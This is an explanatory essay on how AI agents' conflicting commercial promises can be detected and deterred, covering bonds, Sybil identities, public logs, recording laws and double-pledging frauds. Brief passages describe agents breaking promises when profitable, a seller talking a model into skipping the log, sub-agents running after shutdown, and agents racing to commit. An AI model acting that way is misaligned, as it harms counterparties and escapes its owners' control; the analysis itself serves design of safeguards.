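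If signed records determine the amount, the contract pays after a waiting period unless somebody challenges the claim and posts a bond of their own. Claims with missing or subjective evidence go to an arbiter, as do claims based on records that only the operator has signed, since the operator could have invented them. Leaks and irreversible transfers are excluded because nobody can limit the damage in advance.

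In simulations, the system cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with repair alone, but an ordinary escrow company with the same payment rules did exactly as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the blockchain matters when the parties distrust whoever would hold the money. Settling a claim on it can be expensive. At one illustrative price for computation on the Base network, it cost $278, more than half the value of a $500 sale, but at the test network's price it cost less than a cent.

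The simulations also exposed two weaknesses. When nobody challenged inflated claims, uncompensated losses grew fivefold. A challenger who posts $100 against the claimant's $100, and spends $10 on checking, makes money on average only if

100p − 100(1 − p) − 10 > 0,

where p is now the chance of winning. That requires more than 55% confidence. With bonds of $20 it requires 75%, so small false claims are likely to go unchallenged. The other weakness was simultaneous failure. A bond of ten times the maximum payment covered eight claims at once but not sixteen, and a seller that oversells a popular Friday may face more than sixteen.

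### Who receives the money and who loses it

Ethereum burns slashed money, according to eth2book.info's *Part 2*. Burning suits a system where the harm is spread over everyone, but here it would leave B with no machine and no compensation. In the example with five buyers, four don't get the machine. Refunding them costs $2,000, and if each also lost $300 by turning down another supplier, full compensation comes to $3,200. A bond just above $2,500 would deter the sale but not cover these losses, so doing both requires a bond of $3,200.

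Paying victims creates its own temptation. A seller could arrange for a friendly buyer to hold one of the conflicting promises and claim part of the bond. If a share w finds its way back to the seller, the bond must satisfy

D > G/(p(1 − w)).

If half of the penalty returns to the offender, the $2,500 becomes $5,000. The rules can limit this by paying only for losses that buyers can prove and burning the rest. Rewards for reporting a violation should be small for the same reason. An early Ethereum design offered 4% of the offender's deposit, and the current reward is 1/4096. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* adds that a generous reward would encourage spam and false reports.

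The loss of a bond always falls on a person or company, because an AI agent has no money except what somebody gives it. An agent told to maximise its bank balance, like the ones in Vending-Bench, may treat the bond as one more cost and break a promise whenever the gain is larger. A bond works mainly by giving the principal a reason to choose a more reliable model, limit what the agent may sign, or require approval for large deals. On the blockchain Polkadot, people who lend their stake to a validator have shared its penalties, which gives them a reason to choose validators carefully even though they do not run the machines. These penalties range from 0.01% to 100% of the stake, according to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*.

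Principals may be as helpless as those lenders when the fault lies in the model. A small shop cannot inspect Claude or GPT-6, and it would lose its bond over a defect that only the developer could fix. It could try to recover the loss from the developer. Bindschaedler and colleagues also allow an insurer to post the bond, so the shop could pay for that instead. An insurer that covers thousands of agents would see which models double-book and could charge more for them. It would still need to know that a customer with a clean record had not lost a previous bond under another name.

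## Cheap identities and sub-agents

A log ties promises to keys, and a computer can make a new key in a fraction of a second. The seller of machine-hours could register two keys, declare 100 hours for Friday under each, and promise 70 hours to A with one key and 60 to B with the other. Both sum checks would pass. Or it could oversell under one key, drop that key once a monitor publishes the conflict, and return under a new one with a clean record. Economists call this second tactic whitewashing.

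Two sales agents without a shared memory could also make these promises by accident. If each has its own key and its own statement of 100 free hours, neither key's entries show a conflict, and the manager who set up the agents may not notice one either.

### Promises that a new key cannot hide

A monitor still detects a double sale of machine 5, because it compares all bookings of the machine for Friday, whoever signed them. It may be unable to tell whether one owner used two keys or a stranger sold a machine it doesn't have, but B learns of the conflict either way.

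Detecting a broken exclusivity promise, by contrast, can require the monitor to link two keys to the same customer. Suppose a customer promises a supplier to buy drinks only from it in July, then orders from a competitor under a second key. The two statements conflict only because the same customer holds both keys; two unrelated customers could properly sign them.

Unlike a human consultant, an AI agent can work full time for two clients by running as two copies, if its principal pays for twice the computing. Its promises of effort are therefore limited by computing power, which can be metered like machine-hours. Copying doesn't help an agent keep conflicting promises of loyalty, because "we will advise only you" can't be true for two rival clients however many copies there are.

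| Promise | What the monitor looks up | Must it know who is behind the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 5 on Friday | The machine | No |
| 60 hours from a pool of 100 | The pool's account | No, if the data centre countersigns every sale |
| An agent's full-time effort | The computing power set aside for it | No, if the provider vouches for it |
| Buying from one supplier only | All the customer's orders | Yes |

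### Douceur's result on Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave the attack its name, shows that participants can't reliably prevent it without a trusted authority that vouches for identities. In his model, participants know each other only through messages, so the holders of two keys can prove they are different parties only by doing something together that one party could not do alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle within the same minute.

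Such tests have four weaknesses:

- A company with 1,000 times the computing power of the smallest participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, one computer can pass any number of them, because it is free again after each.
- If new keys can get in on the word of q existing members, q colluding members can admit as many fake ones as they like. Fewer can do it if they have enough computing power.
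- If the members don't coordinate when they test, even an attacker with minimal resources can deceive a different group of q members each time. With 100 honest members and q = 5, that allows 20 identities.

Avoiding all four would require participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and more participants vouching for each new key than there are cheats. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system, even though his model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives on time. The result doesn't apply where a trusted authority exists. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by such an authority as the only remedy that could eliminate the attack, but notes that somebody usually has to check by hand that each party gets only one certificate.

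### Duplicate identities in practice

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. The security company Wiz gained access to its database and found 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner (*Hacking Moltbook*). Anyone could register millions more with a simple program. A count of agents is therefore nearly useless as a count of independent parties, even though owning many agents isn't misconduct.

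The best measurements concern ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains and publishing reviews of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Owners are not allowed to review their own agents, but they can get around this rule by using a new wallet. A review typically cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 to file, and one top rating could raise the median rated agent's score above 90 out of 100.

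Xiong and colleagues traced the money in reviewers' wallets to whoever had first sent them funds. By this test, 59% to 91% of reviewers belonged to coordinated groups. A common source of funds is a clue rather than proof, since one company can fund wallets for many unrelated people. But without the suspicious reviews, 78% and 87% of rated agents on two of the blockchains had no reviews left. (On Ethereum the figure was 16%.)

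### What free identities cost honest newcomers

If cheats can always return as newcomers, buyers have reason to treat all newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculate the resulting loss. In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs. Both earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

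If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But if players can freely change names, a cheater can collect the extra payoff of 1 and return under a new name. Players could deter this by all refusing to cooperate after anyone cheats, but people occasionally press the wrong key, and in a large market one such mistake would ruin cooperation for everyone.

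The best stable arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. They cooperate with established players, who cheat them with some probability q. Suppose α is 0.1. A player who cheats gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round. As a newcomer, the player would then lose 2 if an established player cheats it, and would miss the chance to gain 1 if it meets another newcomer. Cheating doesn't pay if

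0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) ≥ 1,

so q must be at least 0.585. An honest newcomer therefore earns about −0.05 in its first round instead of 1, and recovers only half of the loss later by cheating other newcomers. Overall, the players lose a share α/(2 − α) of what they could have earned, or 5.3% in this example. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better.

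In the market for machine-hours, dues might mean that a new seller gets paid only after delivery or must start with small orders. A 5% loss may be tolerable, but the figure depends on how long players stay. Agents that exist for only a few deals would face these restrictions for much of their existence.

### Fees, reputation and verified principals

An entry fee can replace the dues. The fee itself wastes nothing, because somebody receives the money, but it deters rich players less than poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. With α at 0.1, deterring rich cheats takes a fee of at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, while a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 from taking part, so the fee also keeps out honest poor players. A bond is less of a burden because well-behaved sellers get it back, but small sellers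 still have to raise the money.

Reputation that takes time to earn makes a new key less useful. It can also give a seller more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can keep a 6% fee on the money passing through it or run off with 70%. At $1,000 a month, that is $60 a month or $700 once. If the agent values each month's income 10% less than the previous month's, honesty is worth 60/0.1 = $600 and cheating pays. At $10,000 a month, the advantage of cheating grows from $100 to $1,000. An agent that discounts by only 5% values honesty at $1,200 and has more reason to stay honest as its business grows. (These sums leave out what it could earn after restarting.)

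Buyers can also weaken fake reviews by counting only trust that comes through parties they already know. In *AgentValve* (2026), extra identities can't increase the total trust that honest agents extend to a group. If buyers will risk a total of $500 on a seller and the keys that only it vouches for, adding a hundred keys doesn't raise that limit. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by tracing payments through a buyer's trusted network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating the usual method of following similar buyers. However, an honest newcomer whom nobody in the network has paid would struggle to get its first sale.

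The most direct remedy is to tie each key to a verified person or company. That exposes the seller's business to rivals, so Friedman and Resnick propose a credential that hides its holder but allows only one per market:

1. The seller makes a new key, seals it and sends it to an intermediary, signing the request with its verified company key.
2. The intermediary confirms that this company has not had a credential for this market before, and signs the sealed key without seeing it.
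3. The seller removes the seal. The signature remains valid, and the seller trades under the new key.

If the seller waits a while before using its credential, the intermediary knows that the company has one but not which one. Buyers can refuse other keys, so a seller that uses its one credential commits itself to keeping its record. How broadly to define a market is a matter of judgement. One credential for all sales of computing power would expose more conflicts than one for each trading site, but would also let rivals link more of the seller's deals.

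| Remedy | Main cost | Whom it may exclude | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee or bond | Money for each key | Small sellers | Rich sellers with more to gain |
| Slowly earned reputation | Worse terms at the start | Newcomers that need a large first deal | A trusted seller that cheats once |
| Verified principal | Identity checks and lost privacy | Sellers without papers | New shell companies |
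| One hidden credential per market | Identity checks and an intermediary | Sellers without papers | Borrowed identities |
| One capacity account per principal | Coordination before each sale | Sellers whose principal nobody can verify | Keys left out of the account |

### What current schemes connect a key to

The agent identity schemes of 2025 and 2026 mostly establish that the same key, account or operator is acting again. Gatta and colleagues call this protocol identity and distinguish it from economic identity, which links an agent to somebody who can bear the consequences. ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity. It also makes each identity a transferable token, so a dishonest seller could buy an agent with a good record.

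| Scheme | What it connects the key to | Would it reveal one seller behind two keys? |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | A transferable token and a wallet | No |
| *The Agent Record* | A name, and a statement of who holds the key | Not reliably, since it has no rule of one key per principal |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator sending a web request | Only if both agents use the same operator identity |
| Decentralised identifiers with signed credentials | Whatever the credential's issuer has verified | Only if the issuer checks for duplicates |
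| Mastercard Agent Pay | A cardholder's authorisation to buy | Possibly to the card's issuer, but it covers purchases, not sales |

Reid and colleagues find that decentralised credentials have mature standards but no widely trusted issuer for agents. Proof-of-personhood systems, which use biometrics or social ties to give each human one identity, don't solve this problem. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent has no body to check and costs almost nothing to duplicate. These systems could verify the human behind an agent, but many sellers are companies rather than individuals.

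### Who shares a capacity account

A capacity account adds up all the promises made from one supply of hours, whichever agent signs them. Grouping agents by model instead would produce a false alarm if two rival sellers both used Claude, and it could miss a conflict if one seller used Claude with A and GPT-6 with B. Shared hosting matters more than shared weights, because a company that runs the agents of two rivals and lets them share a memory may be unable to keep a promise of confidentiality to either.

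Grouping agent identities by wallet also fails. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. A monitor that looked only at who registered the identities would treat thousands of customers as one seller. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per address.

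Corporate groups make "principal" hard to define. If two subsidiaries sell machine hours from the same 100-hour pool, their promises belong in one account. If each has its own 100 hours, the group has 200, but a subsidiary that promises 130 is still oversold unless its sister company has agreed to cover the shortfall. There should therefore be one account for each pool of machines, with a separate check on each company that signs. For exclusivity promises, the log would have to record which companies each promise covers, since a buyer could otherwise set up a new company to place the forbidden order.

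Within one company, the principal can divide the hours among its agents. Let cᵢ be the hours allotted to agent i and sᵢ the hours it sells itself. If it passes on allotments cⱼ to sub-agents, it must satisfy

sᵢ + Σcⱼ ≤ cᵢ.

If every agent obeys this rule, total sales can't exceed the principal's 100 hours, however long the chain of sub-agents. But hours can end up with the wrong agent. If one agent has 60 hours and another has 40, neither can sell A its 70 until the second transfers ten to the first. A single shared balance avoids this, but each agent then has to reserve hours from it before making a promise.

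Authority can also be divided by subject. If a sales agent may promise hours but a finance agent must approve discounts, a half-price sale of 60 hours needs both signatures. Until the finance agent signs, a monitor should treat the sale as conditional, and B should not rely on it. Joint owners of the machines have no common principal, so each must sign the limits for the other's agents.

Each delegation should also have an expiry date. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running after a company believes it has shut them down. They also note that without a central provider, it is hard to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. A shared log makes this easier because B's agent already checks it before buying and can look for a revocation at the same time. A promise that the sub-agent logged before the revocation appeared should normally still count, because B could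 not have known that the sub-agent's authority had ended.

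## Promises kept off the log and the rules that make filing necessary

Even a seller with one verified identity and one capacity account can make a promise in a private chat and not file it. Suppose that on Tuesday it privately sells A 70 machine-hours for Friday. The log still shows 100 free hours for Friday, so B's agent finds no conflict and buys 60. Sequence numbers don't help B, because an unfiled promise has no number.

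A may also prefer to keep the promise off the log. The seller may have given A a discount on condition that other customers don't hear of it, or A may not want rivals to know how much computing it buys. If A expects the seller to serve it first whatever the log contains, A loses nothing by not filing, and B, who was not in the chat, bears the loss.

A log therefore needs a reliance rule, under which people honour, enforce or prioritise only the promises recorded in it. Land registries have used such rules for centuries, lenders use them to rank their claims on collateral, and web browsers apply one to certificates.

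### Land sold to two buyers

George C. Parker, a New York con artist of the early 1900s, specialised in selling the Brooklyn Bridge. His buyers got nothing because he didn't own it. Open Casebook's *Recording Acts*, teaching material for law students, moves from Parker to a harder case, in which the seller owns the land but sells it twice. Under the old common law, the earlier buyer kept the land, and the later one often had no way of knowing about the earlier sale.

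Recording laws let a buyer file its deed at a public office, and take the land away from some buyers who don't. American states use three versions:

- **Race.** Whoever records first wins, even if that buyer knew about the other sale.
- **Notice.** The later buyer wins if it paid without knowing about the earlier sale. A recorded deed counts as known, whether or not the buyer looked it up.
- **Race-notice.** The later buyer wins only if it did not know and also recorded first.

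Suppose an owner sells a house to Ann on Monday and to Ben on Wednesday. The table shows who ends up with it.

| What happens | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann records on Tuesday | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Ben doesn't know about Ann; she records on Thursday and he records on Friday | Ann | Ben | Ann |
| Ben doesn't know about Ann; he records on Thursday and she records on Friday | Ben | Ben | Ben |
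| Ben knows about Ann; he records on Thursday and she records on Friday | Ben | Ann | Ann |

Ann can prevent every bad outcome by recording on Monday afternoon, and Ben can avoid most trouble by searching the records before he pays. The rules give each of them a reason to do so.

The second row matches a real case in Florida. A couple mortgaged a property to Olympus for $90,000 in August 2004 and to Argent for $65,000 in December, and Argent did not know about the earlier loan. Olympus recorded its mortgage on 5 January 2005 and Argent recorded on 31 January. The trial court applied a race-notice rule and ranked Olympus first. The appeal court held that Florida has a notice rule and ranked Argent first, although it had recorded second.

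A race rule is the easiest for software to apply, since it depends only on the order of entries. The other two require somebody to find out what a buyer knew. Carol Rose's *Crystals and Mud in Property Law* (1988, excerpted in Open Casebook) describes a court that decided a buyer who saw manure on a piece of land should have asked who was shovelling it. Yet all but a handful of states gave up strict race rules, because judges and legislators disliked letting buyers take land they knew somebody else had bought.

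The same question would arise with agents. If B's agent learns in a chat that A has bought 70 hours but not yet filed, and rushes to file its own purchase of 60, a race rule puts B first. The evidence would be better than it is for humans, because a transcript can show what an agent had read before it acted. The log could rank promises by filing order and let an arbiter change the ranking when a transcript proves that the later buyer knew about the earlier purchase.

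Filing protects a buyer only if others can find the entry. An Ohio company lost out on a claim of $3,331.76 against a man named Bolan because the court's index spelled him "Bolen". Filing promises under public keys avoids misspelled names, but not the problem in a 1912 Minneapolis case. An owner sold a vacant lot to Hughes for $25, then sold it again, for another $25, to two dealers, who passed it on to the board of education. The board recorded its deed promptly, but the dealers had not recorded theirs, so a search under the original owner's name would not have led to the board. Hughes recorded five days before the dealers did, and the court gave him the lot. He counted as the later buyer because he had only just filled in his name on the deed. If a data centre sells hours to the seller, who resells them to A, A's entry should name the entry it draws on, so that a reader can follow the hours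 from one owner to the next.

### Letting the register decide who owns the hours

A recording office stores deeds, and buyers have to work out from them who owns the land. Under title registration, often called the Torrens system, the register determines the owner. A sale transfers the land only when the registrar changes the entry, so a buyer must register to become the owner.

A data centre could apply this to machine-hours by running only jobs whose bookings are in the log, including the seller's own jobs. Suppose the seller has 100 hours and has sold 70 to A in private and 60 to B through the log. The data centre keeps 60 hours for B, so the seller can get at most 40 for A, by passing off A's work as its own. The shortage of 30 hours falls on A, which agreed to the secret deal, instead of on B.

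Rose doubts that such rules stay simple. Torrens registers have exceptions for government claims, fraud and, in some courts, registration errors. Some courts have also gone back to considering what a buyer knew. Under a strict rule, someone can lose a house over a forgotten form, and judges then look for a way around the rule. Rose also observes that people use a good register for more and more kinds of claim, until so many old entries pile up that searching them hardly seems worth the effort. An expiry date on every promise would keep a log from filling up this way.

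### Ranking lenders by filing date

A borrower that pledges its equipment or unpaid invoices usually keeps them, so it can easily pledge them again. Most US states rank the competing lenders under their versions of Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law. A lender files a financing statement, a short public notice. Its claim is "perfected", meaning that it holds against other creditors, once the borrower has granted the claim and the lender has filed or taken another step that the law accepts. Under the New York State Senate's *Priorities among Conflicting Security Interests in and Agricultural Liens on Same Collateral*, competing claims "rank according to priority in time of filing or perfection". Each lender's priority dates from whichever came first, as long as the filing or perfection has been in effect at all times since.

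The Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code's *PEB Commentary No. 30* (2025) works through a case that shows how much the filing date matters. With names and days added, it goes like this:

1. On Monday, North Bank files a notice covering the borrower's payment rights. The borrower has agreed to the filing, but North Bank hasn't bought or lent anything yet.
2. On Tuesday, the borrower pledges one of those rights to South Bank for a loan. South Bank files.
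3. On Wednesday, the borrower sells the same right to North Bank.

North Bank comes first because its notice dates from Monday. It bought the right outright, so nothing is left for South Bank. This is harsh, but South Bank could have found the notice before lending.

The law protects a buyer of this kind of payment right even without a filing, so there was doubt about whether Monday's notice should count, but the Board decided that it does. Filing is therefore useful even where the law does not require it. If North Bank had not filed, its date would have been Wednesday, and it would have owned the right subject to South Bank's claim.

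The first filer also keeps its priority for later loans. In an official example reproduced by the Maine Legislature, a lender makes loans against some machinery in February and April, and a competitor lends against it in between. The lender, as first filer, outranks the competitor on both loans, even if it knew about the competitor when it made the second.

Suppose a log ranked claims to machine-hours by filing order. If A files its 70 hours before B files 60, A gets all 70 and B gets the remaining 30. If A never files, B gets 60 and A gets only 40. At $10 an hour, filing saves A $300 when the seller has oversold, so A has a reason to file even if it doesn't care about B.

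A financing statement names the borrower and the lender and indicates the collateral, which can be as broad as "payment rights". It doesn't have to show how much the borrower owes, which items are pledged, or whether there is a loan at all. The Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code acknowledges that South Bank cannot know whether North Bank will go through with a deal. The notice is mainly a warning to ask questions. A log of this kind would keep A's 70 hours private, but B would have to rely on the seller's answers and could not add up the seller's commitments.

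### Collateral pledged to several lenders

Several large frauds and suspected frauds show what happens when those answers are false. In 2014, lenders discovered that a trading group had borrowed repeatedly against the same metal at the Chinese port of Qingdao, using duplicate and forged warehouse receipts. Citigroup and the trading house Mercuria fought in a London court over about $270 million of metal financing there. In 2018, a Chinese court sentenced the group's head, Chen Jihong, to 23 years in prison.

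The American car-parts maker First Brands filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. Soon afterwards, its advisers were investigating whether it had sold the same invoices more than once. *Who Really Killed First Brands?* (Parlato, 2026) reports that prosecutors indicted the founder, Patrick James, four months after the filing and allege that he obtained billions of dollars in loans by deception. *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5* (2026), from the same series of commentaries, puts the company's debts at $11 billion and reports that two executives have confessed, but leaves open whether James directed the fraud or only owned the company. A judge has since rejected the company's reorganisation plan and ordered its liquidation (Law360, *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*).

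Tricolor, a Texas lender to car buyers with poor credit, collapsed the same month. In August 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued three former executives, alleging that Tricolor pledged the same car loans to several lenders and bond deals at once and that investors are owed about $945 million (Pape, 2026, *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*). The alleged shortfall in collateral is about $800 million, and some bond pools allegedly contained dead loans (Romero, 2026, *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*).

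Tricolor's former chief operating officer has pleaded guilty to criminal charges (Law360, *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*), so part of the case is no longer just an allegation. The founder and former chief executive, Daniel Chu, is still fighting the charges against him. He failed to get the lead charge dismissed, and Law360's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case* describes his attempt to exclude evidence from searches of his communications.

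The British property lender Market Financial Solutions (MFS) collapsed in February 2026 amid suspicions of double pledging. *Skuggbankens kollaps blev guldgruva för jurister* (Colliander, 2026) reports that by October its creditors and former boss were fighting at least 20 court cases, with rival groups competing to seize the remaining assets. The founder, Paresh Raja, is accused of receiving more than £400 million. *MFS collapse triggers probe into failed UK lender's auditors* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Britain's accounting regulator is also investigating accountancy firms linked to MFS.

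Three of the four companies borrowed in countries with well-established public registries, but those registries usually lack the details a lender would need to spot a double pledge.

| Case | Public record | What a lender would ordinarily not find there |
|---|---|---|
| Qingdao | No shared register of warehouse receipts | Other receipts for the same metal |
| First Brands | Financing statements | Which invoices were genuine, and which ones somebody else had bought |
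| Tricolor | Financing statements | Which car loans each lender or bond deal had a claim on |
| MFS | Registers of land and of companies' secured debts | Which of the firm's backers had first claim on each mortgage loan |

Two lenders whose notices both cover "car loans" may both be secure if one has the loans numbered 1 to 5,000 and the other has the rest. A conflict shows up only if both lenders file the number of each loan and each number is a slot. Registries of invoice fingerprints work at that level of detail. They would catch a genuine loan that somebody pledged twice, but they would miss an invented invoice with a new number.

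Lenders can also go wrong by relying on a summary of the register. Law360's *Calif. Man Accused Of Faking Title Policies In $100M Fraud* reports that prosecutors accuse a man of altering title insurance policies to misstate who had first claim on the collateral, costing one bank nearly $100 million. For the same reason, a buyer's agent should fetch the seller's entries from the log itself and ignore any copy or summary the seller sends.

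### Refusing what is not in the log

Browsers make certificate authorities log their certificates, without any court or regulator. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs and attaches the receipts they return. When a user opens the site, the browser checks the receipts against a list of accepted logs. If too few come from accepted logs, the browser shows a warning page instead of the site. Chrome has applied this rule to new certificates since 2018, and Apple's and Mozilla's browsers have followed. Authorities have a strong reason to file because their customers can't use certificates that browsers reject.

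A buyer's agent could likewise refuse to pay for any promise without a proof from the log, and treat the deal as not made. It would still wait for a witnessed checkpoint and run the sum check as usual. The payment software should carry out these checks rather than a language model, because a seller could talk the model into an exception ("the log is slow today, I'll file tonight"). The standard contract should also provide that no promise, discount or extension takes effect until it is in the log.

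A browser that refuses an unlogged certificate protects its own user, whereas A's agent mainly protects B when it insists on filing. In a secret deal, A does not want to insist, and B cannot find the 70 hours in the log however carefully it checks. A few browser makers also decide which certificates nearly all web users accept, while a seller that dislikes filing can look for buyers whose agents don't check. A data centre or payment company that serves a whole market would be better placed to enforce the rule than individual buyers.

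### Making silence risky for the other party

Leitner's proposed intermediary counts only the contracts that traders report, and it works only if it sets the right limit on each trader's contracts. Suppose each trader has $1 to invest in a project that eventually pays $1.80. Halfway through, the project either pays out 50 cents or needs another 50 cents to continue. There are two types of trader, and when one type's projects pay out, the other type's need money. Traders of opposite types therefore insure each other in pairs, and the one whose project pays out gives the other 50 cents. Each trader needs only one such contract, and an honest trader ends up with $1.80.

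A cheat spends its dollar instead of investing it and signs n contracts. Half the time its partners owe it 50 cents each, and it collects. The other half, it owes them and defaults, which costs it nothing because its project was never funded. On average it gets

1 + ½ × 0.5 × n = 1 + 0.25n dollars.

| Contracts the cheat can sign | Average payoff from cheating | Better than $1.80? |
|---|---|---|
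| 2 | $1.50 | No |
| 3 | $1.75 | No |
| 4 | $2.00 | Yes |

The limit should therefore be three. If all of a trader's partners report, the trader can sign at most three contracts and gains more from honesty than from cheating. But if one partner agrees to keep a contract secret, the trader can sign that one and three more, and then gains more by cheating, with the secret partner among the victims. With a limit of two, a secret contract would raise the total only to three, so traders could safely skip reporting and save its small cost. With a limit of four, traders would cheat even if everybody reported.

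This holds even when the two partners can agree to stay silent, because each would then be tempted to default on the other. Without an intermediary, traders have to deposit cash with every contract. The deposits limit how many contracts they can sign but take money away from their projects.

The result assumes that a trader who defaults does so on all its contracts. But a seller of machine-hours can choose which buyers to default on. If it intends to serve its secret buyer first, that buyer is safe and has no reason to report the contract. Leitner's limits would work better against an agent that might take everyone's deposits and vanish. For a seller that stays in business, a data centre that gives priority to logged bookings is probably more effective, because any shortage then falls on the secret buyer.

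The model also allows for several intermediaries, and four with a limit of one contract each can achieve the same as one with a limit of four. A seller's capacity in machine-hours could likewise be divided between two logs that don't share entries, for example 60 hours to one and 40 to the other.

### Deals that a rule cannot reach

A secret promise can change the meaning of a public one. Leitner mentions a deal in which Enron allegedly had the bank Merrill Lynch buy some Nigerian barges temporarily, to make Enron look more profitable. The US Justice Department said in 2003 that Enron had promised the bank a return on its investment in a secret oral "handshake". A log would have shown an ordinary sale, without that promise.

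A rule that unlogged side letters have no legal effect does little while both parties are willing to keep their promises. If they later disagree, neither can enforce the secret terms, and a cautious company may decide not to rely on them for that reason. Secret promises between agents can be easier to detect than those between people, because agents usually make them in text and an auditor who has the transcripts can compare them with the log. However, principals that want secrecy can delete the transcripts or make the deal themselves by telephone.

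Priority is also useless for a promise with no asset behind it, such as a promise to keep a secret, to advise only one client or to stay out of a market. If a customer promises to buy drinks only from one supplier and then secretly orders from a competitor, the competitor can deliver the drinks and get paid without having priority over anyone. The supplier can ask for a right to inspect the customer's purchases, or for a bond that it can claim if an undisclosed order comes to light, but both depend on somebody finding the order.

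A seller dealing across borders can file its promise to A in one country's log and its conflicting promise to B in another's, so that neither log shows the conflict. Within the United States, Article 9 reduces this problem by normally requiring a lender to file where the borrower is located, not where the collateral is. Each seller could similarly have one home log, named in the credential for its key. Courts in other countries might still enforce an unlogged promise, since a market's rules bind only those who have agreed to them or whose law adopts them. The data centre could refuse to run the job, but the seller might then owe the foreign buyer damages.

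### Costs, false filings and buyers who did not know

Buyers may not bother to file small purchases. If one seller in 50 oversells, filing is worth $6 on average to A, which would lose $300, but at most 20 cents to somebody buying a single $10 hour. A fee or a delay could easily outweigh 20 cents. Land law exempts small interests. Alaska's recording rule leaves out leases of less than a year, and North Carolina's covers only leases of more than three years. Exempting small sales of machine-hours would be risky, because an agent can make a hundred of them in an afternoon. A better rule would let the seller file one total for each batch of small sales, with a hash that lets each buyer check that the total includes its own purchase.

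False filings are the opposite problem. Powell (2017), a Delaware lawyer, describes bogus financing statements filed to harass or defraud. Many of those meant to harass come from prison inmates. A false claim on record can make a lender hesitate to lend to an innocent borrower. Several states let filing-office staff reject or remove suspicious notices, assuming they can simply restore a genuine one removed by mistake. But Powell warns that another lender may have searched the records and made a loan before the notice is restored.

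A log can block most of this by rejecting any claim on a seller's hours that the seller hasn't signed. The seller could still make false claims itself, such as promising all 100 hours to a friendly company on Monday to make Friday look sold out and push up prices, or to put the friend ahead of genuine buyers if the business fails. An entry that reserves hours should therefore expire quickly unless the log receives evidence of payment. Honest buyers could still use short reservations to keep their place while they finish negotiating, as North Bank did with its early notice.

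The hardest cases involve people who did nothing dishonest and had never heard of the rule. A small shop might let an agent buy 40 hours in a chat, pay in advance, and discover on Friday that a later buyer has priority because its agent filed. Land registries have disadvantaged many such people. Open Casebook cites an estimate that about 20,000 homeowners, or 15% of those who applied for federal housing aid in Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina, lacked clear title on record. Many had inherited their homes without paperwork, and this was one reason poorer neighbourhoods received less help.

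Agents can reduce this harm because they can file every promise by default, even if their owners don't know that a log exists. The market can also limit the consequences of not filing. If an unlogged promise loses only its priority, the shop ranks behind the buyer that filed, but the seller still owes the shop a refund and compensation. If the rules made the promise void, the seller could keep the shop's money and would have a reason to look for customers who don't know they have to file.

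## Commitment races and collusion under a fast public log

A rule that favours whoever files first gives honest buyers a reason to file promptly, but it can also reward an agent for binding itself before it has thought. Suppose A and B run a joint job on Friday's machines and an unexpected repair bill arrives. Each can insist that the other pay. The table shows their profits in thousands of dollars, with A's first. The payoffs come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), and the repair bill is added for illustration.

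| | B insists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A gives way | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves. If B knows that A cannot back down, B does best to give way and earn 1 instead of losing 9. So the first company to bind itself visibly to insisting gets 5. If both bind themselves before either sees the other do it, neither gives way and both lose. The contest to bind oneself first is called a commitment race.

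### Why agents might commit before thinking

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens anyone who seems likely to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself unless its reputation matters enough. An agent that commits early can therefore influence what others do once they learn of the commitment. All the agents would benefit from studying the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

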